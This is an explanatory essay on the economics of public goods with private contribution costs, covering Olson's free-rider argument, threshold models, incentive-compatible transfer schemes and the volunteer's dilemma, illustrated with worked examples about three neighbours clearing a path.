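# Public goods when contribution costs are private: free riding, optimal mechanisms and group size

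## The free-rider problem when costs are private

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group if it reaches anyone in it, because excluding the people who did not help to pay would be impossible or too expensive. Street lighting, national defence and clean air are standard examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines these goods by certain abstract features rather than by who supplies them, so a private firm can supply one just as a government can. A good is public only for a particular group. *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), gives the example of a parade, which is a public good for the people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for those who must buy a ticket to the stands. In this sense, anything a group wants in common is a public good for its members, such as higher wages for a union,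 a tariff for the firms in one industry, or a drained field for the neighbours who share it.

People who will benefit from a good whether or not they contribute have a reason to let others produce it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes this problem to three circumstances: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member's own contribution probably costs that member more than it returns, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others choose. Each member can then reason that if the others produce the good, they will benefit without contributing, and if the others do not, a lone contribution will not produce it. When enough people reason this way, all of them can end up worse off than if all had contributed. Sometimes a few members still produce the good and the rest free ride. Sometimes nobody produces it,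 and the group has a free-rider problem even though nobody is getting a free ride.

David Hume observed in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that group size affects whether people cooperate. In his example, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, since each sees that the project will fail if they don't do their part, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

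### Olson's claim about large groups

Olson argued that unless a group is quite small, or something forces or separately rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Until the 1960s many economists and political scientists had assumed that they would. His argument starts from a competitive market, where all the firms in an industry would like a higher price, but each gains by selling more, so the price falls. A lobby for government price supports has the same problem, because one firm's dues will not decide whether the law passes, and the firm benefits from the higher price whether or not it paid. Olson's hardest test case was the state. Patriotism is about as strong a motive as any organization can draw on, yet no major modern state has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions.

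On this account, larger groups are less likely to provide a public good for several reasons. Each member receives a smaller fraction of the total benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to bear the whole cost themselves, and the costs of organizing, such as bargaining and staff, rise. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. A latent group acts only if there are selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that individuals receive according to whether they did their share. The dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson 2008) cites the closed shop, which makes union membership a condition of employment, and farm organizations that take their dues out of the rebates farmers receive from associated cooperatives. The unemployed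 have no such incentives and have not organized anywhere.

Olson held that the purpose of organizations is to advance common interests, and that every group beyond the smallest needs at least tacit coordination to obtain a public good. But an organization that serves everyone in a group is itself a public good, so members of a large group have no more reason to support it than to contribute to the good it is meant to provide. In his theory, large groups therefore will not even form organizations without coercion or separate incentives.

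A critic had suggested to Olson that an existing organization could collect pledges and go ahead only if nearly everyone signed. Olson answered in a footnote that a self-interested person would pledge only if that one pledge decided whether the good was provided, and that anyone in that position would hold out for a bribe. His answer leaves open what an organization could do if it had no power to pay or punish its members, but asked them what they were willing to do and made the outcome depend on their answers. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey 2024) takes Olson as its starting point and works out how much such an organization can achieve.

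### The threshold model

Their model has n members and a threshold m. The group succeeds if at least m members are active, where being active might mean attending a rally, joining a strike or giving up an afternoon. Success is worth v to every member, including those who did nothing. Being active costs a member c, and the member bears that cost whether or not the group succeeds. That gives four payoffs:

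| | Fewer than m members active | At least m members active |
|---|---|---|
| Member is not active | 0 | v |
| Member is active | −c | v − c |

Each member knows their own cost, called their type, but not anyone else's. Everyone knows the distribution F from which costs are drawn, where F(c) is the probability that a member's cost is at most c. Costs are independent, so knowing their own cost doesn't help a member predict the others'. Costs lie between 0 and 1, with the upper limit set to 1 by choice of units.

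The table shows when a member benefits from acting. If fewer than m − 1 others are active, the group fails whether or not the member acts, and if m or more are active, it succeeds either way. In both cases, acting only costs the member c. Acting changes the outcome only when exactly m − 1 others are active. The member is then pivotal and gets v − c by acting instead of 0. A self-interested member therefore acts only if v multiplied by the probability of being pivotal covers the cost. Idleness is not harmful in itself, because m active members are enough and any further activity is wasted. Ideally, only the m members with the lowest costs act.

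The model departs from Olson by assuming that the benefit v stays the same as the group grows, so a member of a group of a million gains as much from success as a member of a group of ten. This removes the dilution of benefits, which Olson put first among the reasons why large groups fail. If large groups fail in this model too, the cause must be the small chance that any one member is pivotal and the members' ability to hide their costs.

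The required share of active members, m/n, determines how demanding the threshold is for a large group. Under constant returns to scale, the share stays fixed. If two thirds must act, a group of 3 needs 2 active members and a group of 300 needs 200. Under increasing returns to scale, the share falls towards zero. For example, a threshold equal to the square root of n requires 10 active members out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000. The subscript in m_n indicates that the threshold may change with n. The outcome in very large groups depends on how fast the share falls.

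### Three people and a job for two

For example, suppose three neighbours want to clear a path they share, and the job takes two of them, so n = 3 and m = 2. Let v = 0.8, and let costs be uniform on 0 to 1, so that all costs in that range are equally likely and F(c) = c.

Clearing the path is worth 2.4 in total to the three neighbours. The two who do the work bear a cost of at most 1 each, so the total cost cannot exceed 2. The path is therefore always worth clearing, whatever the individual costs, and an organizer who could give orders would always have it cleared. If the group fails to clear it, the cause is incentives rather than the cost of the work.

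A neighbour may still be unwilling to act. With probability one fifth, a neighbour's cost exceeds 0.8, and such a neighbour loses by acting even when pivotal: at a cost of 0.9 the payoff is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If v were at least 1, the highest possible cost, the only difficulty left would be coordination, as Battaglini and Palfrey point out. An organizer could settle who acts by drawing m names from a hat, and nobody drawn would refuse on learning that the group could not succeed without them. With v = 0.8, someone whose name is drawn may refuse. The group cannot succeed by consent if two or three of the neighbours have costs above 0.8, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. So no arrangement that lets members refuse and pays them nothing can raise this group's chance of success above 89.6 percent.

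### Mechanisms and the conditions on them

A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes in advance what outcome follows from every combination of messages members might send, such as votes, bids or raised hands. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960. It covers so many institutions that finding the best one would be hard without the revelation principle, which narrows the search to direct mechanisms, where members simply report their types. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a pattern of behaviour in which each member does as well as possible given what the others do. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome and makes honesty each member's best choice.

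The three neighbours can illustrate the proof. In the equilibrium of a meeting, those with costs below 0.5 raise a hand and the others don't. A mediator could replace the meeting by collecting the costs in confidence and raising a hand for everyone who reports less than 0.5. A neighbour with a cost of 0.3 who reports 0.7 then gets exactly what they would have got by keeping their hand down at the meeting. They chose to raise it there, so keeping it down can't be better for them, and they gain nothing by lying to the mediator. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) extends the argument to actions. The mediator also works out what each person would have ended up doing under the original rules, including any disobedience, and recommends that action.

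It is therefore enough to study direct reports of cost, even though few real groups ask for them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) acknowledges that the principle has a gap, because a mechanism may have several equilibria and nothing guarantees that people settle on the good one.

A direct mechanism must meet up to three conditions, depending on the organizer's powers. Incentive compatibility means that no member gains by misreporting their cost when the others are honest. Consider the rule that the two neighbours with the lowest reported costs must do the work. If reports are honest, this rule minimizes the total cost, which averages 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. But a neighbour who reports a cost of 1 avoids the work and still gets 0.8. An honest neighbour with a cost of 0.5 must work unless both others have lower costs. That exception has a probability of one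 quarter, so the honest neighbour expects only 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425. Everyone would therefore exaggerate their cost. Paul Samuelson warned in 1954 that people would send false signals of this sort about public goods, though he had in mind people understating their interest in the good.

The interim participation constraint requires that each member, knowing their own cost but not the others', expects to be no worse off by joining. A random draft, which picks two neighbours by lot and requires them to act, satisfies this constraint here. It is also incentive compatible, because it ignores the reports. Each neighbour works with probability two thirds, so one with cost c expects 0.8 − (2/3)c, which is still about 0.13 when c is 1. If v were 0.6, neighbours with costs above 0.9 would decline. In general, even the member with the highest cost gains by joining a random draft if v exceeds m/n,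 or equivalently if the total benefit nv exceeds the worst possible total cost m. The constraint is lenient, however, because it compares joining with a payoff of zero, as though the group would get nothing without the member. Someone who could stay out while the other two cleared the path would get 0.8.

Obedience requires that a member who is asked to act finds it worthwhile at that point. The random draft fails this requirement. A neighbour with a cost of 0.9 is willing to enter the draw because their expected payoff is 0.2, but if picked, they lose 0.1 by working and nothing by refusing. Battaglini and Palfrey make the same point with a community event that needs three volunteers out of ten and is worth 0.5 to each member. Everyone would agree to a lottery for the three places, but anyone with a cost above 0.5 would refuse if picked. They call an organization weak if it must respect obedience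 and cannot use transfers, which are money payments that depend on what members report. A strong organization needs to satisfy only incentive compatibility and interim participation.

The conditions reflect two obstacles: members hide their costs (adverse selection), and they would rather let others act (moral hazard). The example of the three neighbours shows the effect of each obstacle alone. If costs are hidden but everyone who joins must do as they are told, the random draft always succeeds, and the only loss is that the two neighbours picked by lot bear an average total cost of 1.0 instead of 0.75. If costs are visible but nobody has to act, the organizer can name the two neighbours with the lowest costs. When both costs are below 0.8, each of the two goes ahead, knowing that the job fails without them, so the group reaches the ceiling of 89.6 percent. The obstacles do great damage only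 together, because a neighbour with a low cost can then pass for one who would refuse.

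## Paying people to report honestly: the transfer schemes of the 1970s

A group that can collect and pay out money can make honesty worthwhile. Paul Samuelson, who warned of false signals in 1954, doubted that any such scheme could work for public goods. He later summed up his 1954 paper as showing the "fatal inability" of any decentralized market or voting mechanism to reach the best level of public spending. During the 1970s, several economists found schemes that elicit the truth. All of them rely on transfers and assume that money and costs are interchangeable, so that a payment of 0.1 exactly makes up for an extra cost of 0.1.

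### Charging members for their effect on others

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, considered a good whose quantity a group must choose, such as the number of street lamps. The government assigns each person a price per lamp, and these prices add up to the cost of a lamp. People then report how much they would pay for each further lamp, and the government keeps adding lamps as long as the reported values cover the cost. The assigned price determines a fixed charge, which people cannot change by what they report. For each lamp that their report adds, they also pay a variable charge equal to its cost minus what everyone else said they would pay for it. If a lamp costs 100 and the others would together pay 70, the person whose report adds it pays 30. That person gains only if the lamp is worth more than 30 to them, which is also when its total value exceeds its cost. Someone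 who overstates their demand buys lamps for more than they are worth to them, and someone who understates it misses lamps they would have been glad to pay for.

Groves reached the same principle in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) by studying a problem inside a firm. The head of a conglomerate must divide a scarce resource among its divisions, but only the division managers know how productive their divisions are. A manager who cares only about their own division's profit will exaggerate its productivity. Groves let each manager keep that profit and added a payment equal to the profit the head expects from all the other divisions, given the managers' messages, minus a constant that works like a franchise fee. Each manager's income then rises and falls one for one with the profit of the whole firm, so a false message that draws resources away from a better use costs the manager more than it brings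 in, even if the head cannot tell that it is false.

In all these schemes, each member receives the others' total payoff, calculated from the reports, minus an amount that the member's own report cannot change. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report, so members don't need to form opinions about one another's costs or honesty.

Suppose the three neighbours with a path to clear are Ana, Ben and Cora, with costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Success is worth 0.8 to each and the job takes two people, so Ana and Ben should do it. The group can pay each neighbour the total that the other two get, minus what those two would get if that neighbour were excused from work. When Ana works, Ben gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and Cora gets 0.8, a total of 1.2. If Ana were excused, Cora would have to work and the total would fall to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Ana therefore receives 0.7,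 which is the cost that Ana's work saves Cora. Ben receives 0.7 for the same reason. Cora receives nothing, because Ana and Ben would do the same work if Cora were excused.

In general, the two neighbours with the lowest reports work, and each receives a payment equal to the highest report. Workers' reports affect whether they work, but cannot raise their payment, because it depends on someone else's report. If Ben reported 0.75, Cora would work instead, and Ben would lose a payment of 0.7 for work that costs him 0.4. If Cora reported 0.3, she would replace Ben and receive 0.4, which would now be the highest report, for work that costs her 0.7.

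### Why the payments do not balance

The neighbours must now raise 1.4 to pay Ana and Ben. An equal tax takes about 0.467 from each neighbour and leaves Cora with 0.8 − 0.467 = 0.333. Suppose Cora reports 0.45 instead of 0.7. That is still the highest report, so Ana and Ben still do the work, but each now receives 0.45. The bill falls to 0.9 and the tax to 0.3, which leaves Cora with 0.5. Cora has a reason to lie because the tax depends on Cora's report.

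To preserve honesty, each neighbour's tax must depend only on the other two reports. No set of taxes with this property can always raise the right amount. Suppose that every cost is either 0.2 or 0.6, which gives eight possible cases. The payments total 0.4 if all three costs are low and 1.2 in the other seven cases. One case has no high costs, three have one, three have two and one has three. If we add the totals for cases with an even number of high costs and subtract the rest, we get 0.4 − 3.6 + 3.6 − 1.2 = −0.8. We can do the same sum for Ana's tax. The eight cases form four pairs that differ only in Ana's own cost. Her tax is the same in both cases of a pair, but we add it in one and subtract it in the other, so the sum is zero. It is also zero for Ben and Cora. The taxes therefore cannot match the payments in all eight cases, because the two sums would then be equal.

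A different payment rule would not solve the problem. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the schemes Groves had proposed are the only ones that combine dominant-strategy honesty with efficient outcomes. Their theorem assumes that people may have any preferences, and Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended it to narrower sets, including costs between 0 and 1. In the case of the three neighbours, if two reports by Ben led to the same work but different payments, with the other two reports fixed, he would always send the better-paid one. There can therefore be only one payment for working and one for not working. The gap between them must equal the cost at which the efficient rule stops assigning Ben the work, which is the higher of the other two reports. With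 any other gap, Ben would lie at some costs near that point. The scheme can still add to each person's payment an amount that depends on the others' reports, but the sum over eight cases shows that no such amounts can balance the budget. The group can therefore have any two of dominant-strategy honesty, efficiency and a balanced budget, but not all three.

This matters less if someone outside the group can take any surplus and cover any shortfall. Clarke's charges always raise at least the cost of the good and usually more, but the government cannot hand back the actual surplus without affecting what people report. Clarke proposed paying out the expected surplus in advance. Similarly, the neighbours could each pay a fixed tax of 0.5. The highest of three uniform costs averages 0.75, so the payments average 1.5, exactly what the tax raises. With Ana, Ben and Cora's costs, 0.1 is left over,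 but if the highest cost were 0.9, the group would be 0.3 short and would have to borrow it. Clarke thought the sums would be small in practice. With more than ten participants and assigned prices about 10 percent away from people's actual valuations, the surplus would be at most 0.05 percent of the cost of the good.

Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, were more worried about the cost. They examined a yes-or-no public project under a version of Groves's scheme that subtracts nothing from the subsidies, so their total grows with the square of the number of people asked. One remedy is to ask only a random sample and accept some wrong decisions. They found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In a simulation where the government had no prior reason to think the project good or bad, the best sample from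 a million people was 238. The government must also commit to following the sample's reports, even if its other information points the other way, or people would lose their reason to be honest.

Green and Laffont pointed out two more weaknesses, which sampling reduces but does not remove. First, any two people can collude to enrich each other by both reporting an enormous value for the project. Among the neighbours, Cora could report a cost of 1 as a favour to Ana. Under the fixed tax, this would cost Cora nothing and raise the payment Ana receives from 0.7 to 1. Second, a person's report affects their own payoff only if it changes the decision, which becomes less likely as the number of people grows. Reporting honestly is still the best strategy in a large group, but a careless answer costs a person almost nothing.

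### Honesty in expectation

Exact balance is possible when payoffs have a particular quadratic form, but d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), found a much more general solution by weakening the honesty requirement. In their scheme, honesty has to be best only on average, given what members believe about the others' costs (incentive compatibility in the ordinary sense), and not against every possible set of reports.

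Under Groves's scheme, Ana's payment reflects the actual effect of Ana's report on Ben and Cora, so it depends on all three reports. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet replaced the actual effect with the expected one, averaged over everything the others might report, so the payment depends only on Ana's report. This solves the budget problem because Ben and Cora can share the cost of Ana's payment. Their own incentives stay the same, since their reports don't change its size.

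Let G_i(c_i) be the total payoff that everyone except member i can expect when member i reports c_i and the others are honest. The transfer to member i is

t_i = G_i(c_i) − [the sum of G_j(c_j) over all other members j] / (n − 1).

Each member receives their own G and pays 1/(n − 1) of every other member's G. The other n − 1 members therefore pay the whole of each member's G between them, so the n transfers always sum to zero.

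For the three neighbours, G can be worked out directly. Take a neighbour who reports c. The other two receive benefits of 1.6 between them. The cheaper of those two always works, at an expected cost of 1/3. The more expensive one works only if their cost is below c. The higher of two uniform costs has density 2x, so this adds the integral of x × 2x from 0 to c, or 2c³/3. That gives G(c) = 1.6 − 1/3 − 2c³/3. The constants cancel in the formula for the transfers, and with the neighbours labelled i, j and k, what remains is

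t_i = (c_j³ + c_k³ − 2c_i³)/3.

A neighbour with cost c who reports r avoids the work only if both others report less than r, so the probability of working is 1 − r². Raising the report by a small amount d reduces that probability by about 2rd, which saves 2rcd in expected cost. The higher report also reduces the expected transfer by 2r²d, so the net gain is 2r(c − r)d. This is positive when r is below c and negative when r is above c, so the best report is the true cost.

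The table shows the outcome for the costs in the example if everyone is honest. The two arrangements assign the same work, so the payoffs total 1.9 in both.

| | Cost | Payoff with payments of 0.7 and an equal tax | Balanced transfer | Payoff with balanced transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.933 | +0.135 | 0.835 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.633 | +0.072 | 0.472 |
| Cora | 0.7 | 0.333 | −0.207 | 0.593 |

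Ben does half the work under the balanced scheme and ends up with less than Cora, who does none. Ben would have done better to report 0.75. Cora would then have done the work, and Ben would have paid 0.167 and ended up with 0.633. But Ben doesn't know the other two costs when reporting, and averaged over all the costs the others might have, reporting 0.75 gives Ben 0.51 while reporting the truth gives 0.59. The drawback of balancing the budget this way is that members can regret their honesty afterwards, and anyone who learns the others' costs in advance may want to lie.

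Averaged over all possible costs, the payoff is 0.55 per head. Each neighbour always gets the benefit of 0.8, and the total cost of the work averages 0.75, or 0.25 per head. No mechanism can do better, since the two neighbours with the lowest costs always clear the path. Choosing two neighbours at random would give 0.47 per head. A neighbour with cost c has an expected payoff of 0.967 − c + c³/3, which falls from 0.97 at a cost of zero to 0.30 at the highest possible cost.

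The scheme requires more knowledge than Clarke's or Groves's. The organizer must know the distribution of costs to calculate G, and the members must believe in the same distribution. If Ben expects the others' costs to be lower than the organizer assumed, the transfers no longer give Ben the right incentive. The proof also assumes that costs are independent. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called this assumption very restrictive and showed that a weaker condition on beliefs is enough when there are finitely many possible costs.

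### Members who cannot refuse

An organization that uses balanced transfers must be able to enforce both the transfers and the work it assigns. Suppose the three costs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The neighbour with a cost of 0.9 has to work and also owes a transfer of about 0.2, which gives a payoff of about 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.3. Refusing both would give zero, so the scheme works only if the group can punish refusal, for example with a fine. Under the Clarke and Groves schemes, this neighbour would receive 0.95, which covers the cost of the work, but the group would still need the power to tax all three.

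Every neighbour is willing to join here, because even one with a cost of 1 expects 0.30. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) present a general test, which they credit to Steven Williams, of whether efficiency is compatible with a balanced budget and voluntary joining. If the organizer makes Groves's payments and subtracts nothing, each member ends up with the whole group's gain. The gain is then paid out n times but arises only once, which leaves a deficit of n − 1 times the expected gain. The organizer can cover the deficit with entry fees, but some types will stay out if a member's fee exceeds what that member would expect to receive with the least favourable type. Efficiency, a balanced budget and voluntary joining are compatible if and only if the highest fees that keep every type in cover the deficit.

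The three neighbours pass this test. The expected gain is 2.4 − 0.75 = 1.65, so the deficit is twice that, or 3.3. A neighbour with a cost of 1 leaves the work to the other two, whose expected total cost is 1, and so expects a gain of 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. Three fees of 1.4 raise 4.2, which is 0.9 more than the deficit. Split three ways, this surplus gives the 0.30 that a neighbour with a cost of 1 expects overall.

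If success were worth only 0.4 to each neighbour, the job would be worth doing whenever the two lowest costs added up to less than 1.2. An organizer who followed that rule would face a deficit of 0.95 but could raise at most 0.86 in fees, so the scheme would fail. The neighbours could fix this by giving up the most expensive cases. If they went ahead only when the two lowest costs added up to less than 1, which happens three times in four, the fees would cover the deficit and everyone would be willing to join.

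A very large group cannot avoid a shortfall in the same way. Suppose that two thirds of its members must act. The two thirds with the lowest costs have costs between 0 and 2/3, and each must receive about 2/3, because any of them could claim a cost that high. The payments come to 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44 per member, while the work costs only 0.22. If success is worth 0.8 to each member, those whose costs are too high for them to work still gain 0.36 after paying their share, so the group passes the test however large it is. If success is worth 0.4, the good is still worth nearly twice what it costs to produce, but those members would have to pay 0.44 for it and would rather stay out. Going without the good when costs are high doesn't help, because in a large group the total cost of the work is almost the same every time. The three neighbours could avoid the shortfall by sometimes leaving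 the path uncleared, but a large group faces it in nearly every case and, if it cannot compel people to join, almost never gets the good.

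## Groups with no organizer: the participation games of the 1980s and after

A group that cannot tax its members or pay its workers may have no organizer. Its members then decide separately and at the same time whether to act, without talking first. Battaglini and Palfrey call this an unorganized group and use it as the lower bound for measuring every organization.

### When everyone knows the costs

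Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied a version of the threshold model in which every member has the same cost and everyone knows it. Suppose clearing the path is worth 0.8 to each of the three neighbours and costs each worker 0.3, and the job still takes two. If Ana and Ben work, neither gains by staying at home, since the job would then fail, and Cora has no reason to join them. The efficient outcome is therefore an equilibrium. But each pair of neighbours gives a different equilibrium of this kind, and nothing in the model determines which pair will work. It is also an equilibrium for all three to stay at home, because nobody can clear the path alone.

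If the neighbours have no way to assign roles, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which each goes out with the same probability p. A neighbour will leave the choice to chance only if working and staying at home are equally good. One neighbour's work decides the outcome when exactly one of the other two goes out, which has probability 2p(1 − p), so the condition is 0.8 × 2p(1 − p) = 0.3. The two solutions are p = 0.75, where the path gets cleared 84 percent of the time, and p = 0.25, where it gets cleared 16 percent of the time. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than one half, no p would satisfy the condition if the work cost more than 0.4, and nobody would go out.

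Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered a rule that refunds contributions when too few people contribute. They found that each mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which the expected number of contributors is higher. In the example, p rises from 0.75 to 0.77. The refund matters much more when the cost is 0.5, because without it nobody would contribute, while with it p is 0.55 and the group succeeds 57 percent of the time. Refunds are possible when people contribute money, but not when they contribute work they have already done.

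In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) studied how the best equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike changes as the group grows and the job stays the same, for thresholds above one. A larger group has more potential contributors, but each contributes less often, and earlier work had left open which effect is larger. Nöldeke and Peña proved that the second is. Both the probability of success and the payoff per member fall with every member added, until the group reaches a critical size beyond which nobody contributes.

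For a two-person job with a cost of 0.3, the critical size is 27. The probability of success falls from 84 percent with three people to 29 percent with 27, and is zero with 28. At a low enough cost there is no critical size. If the cost were 0.16, a fifth of the benefit, the probability of success would fall from 96 percent with three people towards a floor of 72 percent in very large groups. Each person's probability of contributing would approach zero, but the number of contributors would still average about 2.5. So Palfrey and Rosenthal were right that mixed equilibria "disappear" in large groups, in the sense that each member almost never contributes, but the good can still be provided. Nöldeke and Peña read their result as confirming Olson's claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests. That result depends on choosing the best equilibrium. In the equilibrium with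 less participation (p = 0.25 in the example), payoffs rise with group size, though that equilibrium is unstable, since a small change in what members expect of each other moves the group away from it.

### The cutoff when costs are private

In *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988), Palfrey and Rosenthal let people differ in altruism, meaning how much satisfaction they get from contributing. Each person knows their own altruism but not the others'. Subtracting this satisfaction from the cost of contributing gives each person a private net cost, so the analysis is much the same as when the costs themselves differ. One difference is that a sufficiently altruistic person has a negative net cost and contributes regardless of what the others do.

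With private costs, nobody has to leave anything to chance. If a member believes that each of the others will act with probability p, independently, the probability of being pivotal (exactly m − 1 others acting) is

B = [(n − 1)! / ((m − 1)! (n − m)!)] × p^(m−1) × (1 − p)^(n−m).

The member acts only if vB covers the cost, so vB is that member's cutoff. If all members use the same cutoff c*, each acts with probability F(c*), and in equilibrium the belief p has to equal this probability. That gives the condition for an unorganized group:

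c* = v × [(n − 1)! / ((m − 1)! (n − m)!)] × F(c*)^(m−1) × (1 − F(c*))^(n−m).

When the job takes more than one person, c* = 0 always satisfies this equation. In that solution, nobody acts because nobody expects anyone else to. A positive solution may also exist.

For the three neighbours, with costs uniform between 0 and 1 again, the equation is c* = 0.8 × 2c*(1 − c*). Dividing by c* leaves 1 = 1.6(1 − c*), so c* = 0.375. Each neighbour works if their cost is at most 0.375, and the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

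| Neighbours who go out | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | Path not cleared |
| One | 44% | Path not cleared, one person's work wasted |
| Two | 26% | Path cleared |
| Three | 5% | Path cleared, one person's work unnecessary |

The group succeeds 32 percent of the time, far below the ceiling of 89.6 percent. The most common outcome is that only one neighbour turns up. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.316 = 0.253 per head and the expected cost is 0.375²/2 = 0.070, which leaves welfare of 0.183 per head. Welfare per head would be 0.47 under a random draft and 0.55 under the balanced transfers of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet.

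The neighbours are unlikely to get stuck at a cutoff of zero. If Ana expects the other two to work at costs up to 0.1, her best cutoff is 1.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.144. The others can reason the same way, and their cutoffs rise towards 0.375.

Agreeing on roles in advance makes things worse here, although it solved the problem when everyone knew the costs. Suppose Ana and Ben are to do the work and Cora is to stay at home. Ana will go only if her cost is below 0.8 times the probability that Ben goes, so she goes at most 0.8 times as often as he does. By the same reasoning, he goes at most 0.8 times as often as she does, and both can be true only if neither ever goes. Without assigned roles, Cora sometimes helped, which made it worthwhile for Ana and Ben to take the risk.

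### Doubling the group

Now suppose there are six neighbours and the path is twice as long, so that four must work. The benefit to each is still 0.8 and the required share is still two thirds. The equation becomes

c* = 0.8 × 10 × c*³ × (1 − c*)².

Dividing by c* gives 1 = 8 × [c*(1 − c*)]². The product c*(1 − c*) is at most one quarter, so the right-hand side is at most one half. No positive cutoff exists, and nobody contributes.

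Suppose each neighbour expects the others to work at costs up to 0.5. The probability that exactly three of the other five go out is then 0.31, so the best cutoff is 0.25. But if everyone uses 0.25, the best cutoff falls to 0.07, and if everyone uses 0.07, it falls to about 0.002, so participation collapses. To find four workers, most of the six neighbours would have to be willing to work, including some with fairly high costs, and they would work only if they were likely to be pivotal. A cutoff of 0.6, for instance, would require a pivotal probability of 0.75, but with six people and a threshold of four that probability cannot exceed 0.35. Success would have to be worth at least 1.6 to each neighbour, twice its actual value, for any positive cutoff to be an equilibrium.

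Battaglini and Palfrey prove that every unorganized group with constant returns has exactly zero chance of success beyond some finite size, and that even members with tiny costs then contribute nothing. Under increasing returns, they find that the outcome depends on whether the threshold grows faster or slower than n^(2/3).

### When one volunteer is enough

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann studied the opposite extreme, in which the threshold is one however large the group becomes. In Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), any one person can produce the good for everyone and would rather do so than go without, but would prefer that somebody else did. For example, one call is enough to report a hazard. *Let George Do It* points out that a large group has a great technological advantage in this game, because the same act benefits more people, but each member also has more people to leave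 it to. Diekmann connected the game with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in 1968. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the game has no dominant strategy, because each person's best choice depends on whether somebody else will act.

Diekmann's players all have the same known cost of volunteering. If the cost is 0.4 and the benefit is 0.8, each person must be indifferent between volunteering, which gives 0.4 for certain, and waiting, which gives 0.8 if anyone else volunteers. The probability that no one else volunteers must therefore be one half, whatever the group's size. With two people, each volunteers half the time and the group succeeds 75 percent of the time. With ten people, each volunteers 7 percent of the time and the group succeeds 54 percent of the time.

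When private costs are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the cutoff equation with m = 1 is c* = 0.8(1 − c*)^(n−1), which has a single solution for every group size.

| People in the group | Known cost of 0.4: each volunteers | Known cost of 0.4: group succeeds | Private costs: each volunteers | Private costs: group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 44% | 69% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% | 25% | 76% |
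| 10 | 7% | 54% | 16% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 3% | 96% |

In both versions, people volunteer less often in larger groups, and the probability that none of the others volunteers equals the cost of whoever is just willing to volunteer, divided by the benefit. When everyone's cost is 0.4, this ratio is one half whatever the group size. When costs are private, the person who is just willing has a cost equal to the cutoff, which falls from 0.44 in a group of two to 0.16 in a group of ten. Someone with a cost of 0.16 will volunteer even if there is only a one-in-five chance that nobody else does. A large group almost certainly includes people with very low costs, who will volunteer even when someone else probably will.

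Success in large groups therefore depends on the lowest cost anyone might have. If costs were uniform between 0.35 and 0.45, the private-cost version would behave much like Diekmann's. The probability of success would be 75 percent with two people and 59 percent with ten, and would approach 1 − 0.35/0.8, or 56 percent, as the group grew. Large groups succeed in the table because some costs are close to zero, not simply because costs are private.

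Costs can also fall when volunteers share the work. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the cost of volunteering drops exponentially with the number of volunteers, and finds that success can then rise with group size if the cost is low enough. In laboratory tests, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but the predicted fall in success usually does not appear.

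### Less success, more welfare

A lone person with a benefit of 0.8 and a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 provides the good whenever the cost is below 0.8, which happens 80 percent of the time. With two such people, the probability that the good is provided falls to 69 percent, but average welfare rises from 0.32 to 0.45 per person.

Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that this holds generally when costs are private. Success can become less likely as the group grows, yet no member is ever worse off, whatever their cost, and those with high enough costs are strictly better off. The reason lies in the cutoff equation. A member whose cost c is below the cutoff volunteers and gets v − c for certain. A member whose cost is above the cutoff waits and loses v only if nobody else volunteers. The expected loss is v(1 − F(c*))^(n−1), which the equation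 says is equal to c*. That member's payoff is therefore v − c*. Combining the two cases, everyone gets

v − (their own cost or the cutoff, whichever is lower).

It is as if each member could either do the job or pay a fee equal to the cutoff to have someone else do it. A larger group always has a lower cutoff, because if the cutoff stayed the same when someone joined, a member whose cost equals the cutoff would be less likely to be pivotal and would stop volunteering. The fee therefore falls for everyone who was paying it. Members with very low costs volunteer anyway, so they are unaffected.

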